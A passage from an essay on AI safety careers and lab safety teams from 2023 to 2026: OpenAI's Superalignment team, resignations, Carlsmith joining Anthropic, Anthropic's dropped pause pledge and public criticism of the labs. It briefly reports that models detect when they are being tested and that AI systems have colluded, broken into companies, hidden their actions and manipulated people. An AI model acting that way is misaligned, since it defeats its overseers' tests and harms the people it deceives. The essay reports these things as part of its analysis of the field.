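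Public attention to AI came too late to explain why the first organizations were founded. ARC, Redwood, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and Conjecture had all started before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Barnes had moved to ARC that summer. The attention probably helped Apollo and METR find money, staff and governments that wanted their advice. The British government held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, a month before METR became independent.

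OpenAI contributed to two of these causes by building GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Members of its safety team may have prompted more new organizations by helping to build these models than by leaving to start their own. But this influence was a benefit only if the models were worth the risk of speeding up AI.

The supply of people had also grown, and the number of new organizations had risen roughly in line with it. Experienced founders were still scarce in 2026. Resolution's founders thought this shortage was limiting how fast funders could spend, and that their own hiring might make it worse. They planned to recruit experienced researchers and did not expect to train people who needed much supervision. A large independent organization can take potential founders away from smaller ones, just as OpenAI and DeepMind may have done in 2016. Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant to fund research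 elsewhere, but that money will help little if the people who could lead the research already work for Resolution.

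## 2023 to 2026: whether the reasons for joining a lab held up

Christiano's hope of changing the labs from inside depended on whether they would listen to their safety staff when doing so required sacrifices. The first serious test came at OpenAI in 2023.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and put Sutskever and Leike in charge. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined. The new team was therefore the successor to the one Christiano had built, but Sutskever, one of the company's founders, now helped to lead it.

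Leike's group continued its work on human feedback and also wanted to train AI systems that could do alignment research. Such experiments compete with products for computing power, so OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023, over four years.

A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the promised 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year or 5 percent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth, which would have let OpenAI keep its promise while giving the team little until 2026. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team should have received about 17 units in its first ten months at 20 percent a year, about 4 at 5 percent, and less than 1 at 1 percent.

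The promise's exact meaning was unclear, but half a dozen people told Fortune that the team never got close to 20 percent. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman but soon rehired him, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. Sutskever and Leike resigned the following May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that the two had led. Leike then joined Anthropic.

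Others left more quietly. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. Those who left included Schulman, another founder of OpenAI, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated, and described people "individually giving up".

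The figures are the count of one former employee, Kokotajlo, who was a critic of the company. Some who stayed moved to other teams, where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record. Still, nobody seems to have offered a different count, and 16 people is about the size of the safety team in 2019, when OpenAI was much smaller.

The episode counts against Christiano's argument that a team with years of practice and good relations with its colleagues would be ready when it mattered. OpenAI had employed alignment researchers since 2016. They had produced RLHF, which helped make ChatGPT possible, and one of the company's founders led their team. If all this did not get them the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised, a long record inside a company gives safety staff less influence than Christiano had hoped.

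### Where safety staff did change practice

Safety researchers have had more success influencing how labs train and test their products. Goldman noted that some of the most effective ways to stop today's language models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons came from people working on AGI safety. RLHF is the best-known example, and it also made the models more useful as products.

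DeepMind's safety researchers have tested its Gemini models for dangerous abilities. The company also has its own version of a responsible scaling policy, though that idea came partly from ARC.

Google had a separate AI responsibility team of about 90 people inside DeepMind, whose work included finding risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving this team into its global affairs organization, closer to its lobbying and public policy staff. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot problems. It is too early to know if they were right, but Google, like any employer, could move the team without its agreement.

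These cases suggest that safety staff tend to get their way when their work is cheap or improves a product. They have more trouble when they need something scarce, such as computing power, or want the company to wait. This seriously weakens the argument for working inside a lab, because Christiano's example of useful influence was persuading a company to give up a risky training method, which might well be expensive. But few cases are public, and a safety researcher who quietly talks colleagues out of a bad idea leaves no record.

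Kokotajlo thought he had learned useful things at OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference. He did not regret joining, but he wished he had left sooner.

### What outsiders can do without a lab

Amodei's argument about working at the forefront of AI has also weakened, because much of the research that needed OpenAI's models in 2020 can now be done outside an AI lab.

Several companies now release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A researcher can look at the calculations inside such a model, change them, and retrain the model on new data. A model with 70 billion parameters is about ten times the size of the largest one in OpenAI's 2020 summarization study. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Retraining all of its parameters takes several times as much memory, but a well-funded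 nonprofit can afford that too.

Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, argues that openness is itself a protection. It told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that businesses could build in whatever safety controls they needed. It also thought it risky for a few companies to decide in private what was safe for everyone else. But open weights also let a careless user remove those controls, so they are better for research than for safety in general.

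Outsiders can now pay per use for the strongest commercial models. They can give a model long tasks, measure how often it lies, or have two copies debate each other, which required much better models than OpenAI had in 2020.

A paying customer still cannot see a closed model's internal calculations, change how the company trains it, or use models the company has not released. These limits matter more as models get better at detecting tests. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that models detecting when they were being tested was "just a daily fact" of the work. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its answers are a poor guide to what it will do afterwards, and researchers have more reason to examine its internal calculations.

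Some outsiders are getting that kind of access. METR studied the most capable internal models of four companies in 2026. In September, *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models at the same level as its own employees. If Anthropic keeps the promise, evaluators will be able to do much of what once required a job there. They still won't be able to decide what the company trains next, and the company could withdraw the promise.

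Access to models is therefore still a good reason to join a lab for certain projects, especially research on how the largest models learn, but it no longer justifies most alignment researchers spending their careers at one.

### From funder to lab

Even so, some of the people best placed to work elsewhere have recently joined labs. Karnofsky had once tried to influence OpenAI as a funder with a seat on its board. He later left Open Philanthropy, which he had cofounded, for a visiting post at the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. Open Philanthropy announced that he would study which AI abilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to notice them early and how to protect the models that had them. In early 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and where he could work on the same problems as an employee.

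Joe Carlsmith followed in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led research on how dangerous advanced AI might be. He now works on Claude's constitution, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. The constitution sets out the character and behavior Anthropic wants its AI to have.

Carlsmith published a long explanation of the move. It is more useful than the interviews from 2017 and 2018 because he wrote it before he started and spent most of it on reasons not to go. His main reason for going was that the job might be the best way for him to help. He had written about the alignment problem from a distance for years and wanted to see what his ideas would look like in practice. No nonprofit could have offered him quite the same work, because very few organizations write the kind of document he would work on for one of the world's most capable models.

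Carlsmith admitted that the constitution might matter less than it seems, because an AI that destroys humanity would most likely be one that ignores its instructions, and a better constitution would not help with that. But he argued that an AI could also follow a badly written constitution into disaster, like King Midas getting what he asked for. Many cases would fall between obedience and open disobedience, and what the constitution said could affect how well training worked. He also thought it could limit what powerful people were able to do with the AI. These are good reasons for somebody to do the work, but weaker reasons to think it is among the most important work in the field.

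Carlsmith also considered whether people should refuse to work for a company that may be making the world more dangerous. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it was unusually likely to share evidence of danger, set good examples for testing and support regulation, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. But he did not think a company's overall effect decided whether someone should work there. He thought a person could do good inside an organization that does harm overall, and believed some people were already doing so at companies he trusted less.

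This reply works for a researcher whose own project is clearly useful, but it could also justify the decision of every safety researcher who joins, including those whose main effect is to help the company recruit and reassure the public.

Carlsmith had no good answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety. Such people may come to think alike or hesitate to criticize the company, and they might do more good if they were spread across nonprofits, governments and other labs. He agreed that this was a real problem and wrote that he was mostly "biting the bullet".

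He also took practical steps to protect his independence. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but the company agreed that he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He planned to manage his finances so that neither leaving nor a fall in Anthropic's share price would cause him hardship. Owning no shares would be a stricter precaution. He said he would leave if he found that he could not write what he wanted.

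### Anthropic's promise to pause

Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or public alignment research. He wished he were more confident that it would, and three months after he joined, Anthropic made that less likely.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had committed the company to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped these unilateral commitments, though it can still decide to pause. Committing in advance is most useful under commercial pressure, when a company would otherwise be tempted to find reasons to continue.

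The argument for dropping the commitment is that a company that stops alone will fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns that this reasoning creates a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments again.

Both sides can be right, depending on a few numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a careful lab and a less careful rival are racing to build superintelligence, and whoever gets there first determines what happens. Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe if the rival builds it with no competition. The careful lab's risk is lower by *g*, its chance of being first is *q*, and competition adds *r* to the risk whoever wins. If the careful lab stays in the race, the total risk is

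*R* − *qg* + *r*

Staying in therefore makes the world safer only if *qg* is greater than *r*. For example, if the rival's risk is 20 percent, the careful lab's is 10 percent, and each has a one-half chance of winning, then *qg* is 5 percentage points. If competition adds 2 points, the total risk is 17 percent, and the careful lab should keep going. If it adds 8 points, the total is 23 percent, and the careful lab has made things worse by taking part.

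The calculation leaves out a better option, which is for both labs to stop until they know how to build the system safely. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, focused on this option in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res 2026). He was unsure whether being able to build a technology more safely than the competition makes it moral to build one that threatens everyone. But he was confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

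Dario Amodei has made some effort to do that. In September 2026 he published an essay that called for slower AI development, with independent evaluators, cooperation between companies and governments, and eventually international agreements. Soares still complained in November that Amodei had changed the subject when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Carlsmith agreed with Soares's main point, that in a wiser world nobody would let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with the present state of knowledge, but they disagreed about where someone worried about AI should work.

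### The departures of September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said he was leaving the industry. He complained that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that he did not claim the work was fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

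Coxon worked on capabilities, so his departure is not direct evidence about what a safety researcher can achieve. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Mills he had not seen it compromise safety. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This is the extra risk *r* in the calculation above. He also thought fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to suspect him of protecting the company's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

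Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he kept his job, but he said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

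Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai left DeepMind at about the same time. Chughtai warned that progress in AI might be outpacing alignment research, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Engels, who had worked on the AGI safety team, feared immense harm from AI within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

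Engels's case is a better test of the original reasons for joining than Coxon's. He enjoyed working at DeepMind, but he left for METR, turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IT之家, he was worried by several recent incidents in which AI systems had colluded with each other, broken into companies, hidden their actions or manipulated people. He thought the damage mattered less than what the incidents suggested about the reliability of increasingly independent systems. At METR he planned to study why alignment fails and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

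Engels could leave in 2026 and still run experiments on powerful AI because Barnes and others had already built an organization that did them. Someone with the same views in 2016 would have had nowhere similar to go, because no nonprofit tested the labs' models then.

### Whether safety teams lend labs credibility

Critics now argue that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it raise money, hire people and influence governments while it builds the technology it warns about. This complaint is broader than the one Hoffman made about OpenAI in 2017.

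*The MisAnthropic Statement* came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the statement, contrasts the company's branding with its attempt to build self-improving AI. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the nonprofit also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

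The signers disagree about almost everything else. They include Soares, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some run their own AI companies and may welcome damage to Anthropic's reputation. Geoffrey Irving's signature is the most interesting for the history of the safety teams, because he worked on safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind and knows from experience what a safety team can and cannot do.

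Steven Adler did safety research at OpenAI and later cofounded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Nobody has surveyed the field on this question.

An Anthropic spokesperson responded to this kind of criticism, though not to the statement itself, in comments to Nolan. The company said it had tried to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a developer could be careful and still succeed commercially, so that companies would compete to be safe. OpenAI and DeepMind followed Anthropic in publishing responsible scaling policies, which is some evidence for this. But competition can also spread looser standards. In July 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were generally retreating from their safety pledges.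 For instance, some that had once broadly prohibited military work now sought it.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic also told Nolan that the company had sometimes struggled to keep its concern for safety as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, which gave Anthropic much of its credibility, but they are now a much smaller part of the company.

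Some of the people who stay criticize their employers publicly. When the head of alignment science says that his employer has no plan for the central problem, he makes it harder for investors and governments to believe that everything is under control. Carlsmith wrote that his choice to work at Anthropic did not mean he endorsed everything it did, and that the company might play a part in human extinction. Kokotajlo described a less open atmosphere at OpenAI in 2024, where communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what researchers could publish.

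Such candor has limited value, however, because it may make the company seem more trustworthy, and Hubinger's warning did not stop Anthropic from training more capable models. The criticism also applies more to some jobs than to others. Finding a serious flaw in Claude is a real contribution even if Anthropic advertises the discovery, but a researcher whose work nobody at the company uses may be contributing mainly to its reputation.

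### The case for founding something instead

In his 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd blames the shortage of founders on the higher status of research. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, a program that trains people for alignment research, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He thinks the difference in status drives talented potential founders out of the field, so research groups grow more slowly and newcomers have fewer places to go. He wants the field to give founders more respect and make it easier for them to start and expand organizations.

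Kidd admitted that he had founded an organization himself and had not backed up all of his claims. His program also benefits when its graduates have more employers to choose from. But his main argument, that a founder can multiply the work of others, is easy to check in principle. If a founder gives up research to start a group of ten researchers who would all otherwise have left the field, the net gain is nine researchers. If eight of the ten would have done equally useful work elsewhere, the net gain is one, because the group adds the work of two people and loses the founder's own.

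The multiplier was probably large for people who could not get a lab job and small for experienced researchers whom several labs wanted. This favors groups that train newcomers. A new group may also contribute more than you would expect from its headcount if it tries an approach that the labs neglect, or if it can publish findings that a company would prefer to withhold.

Founding an organization also costs a researcher more than it did in 2016, even though nonprofits can raise money much more easily. A safety researcher who joined Anthropic early enough now owns shares in one of the most valuable companies in the world, and no nonprofit can offer anything comparable. Founding a company could also make a researcher rich, but another frontier lab would add to the competition that worries people like Coxon.

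Carlsmith and Kidd approached the same problem from opposite sides. Carlsmith knew that too much of the field's talent was going to Anthropic but went anyway, because the job he wanted was there. That may well have been the right decision for him, but if enough people make the same decision for equally good reasons, the field will still have too few experienced people outside the labs.
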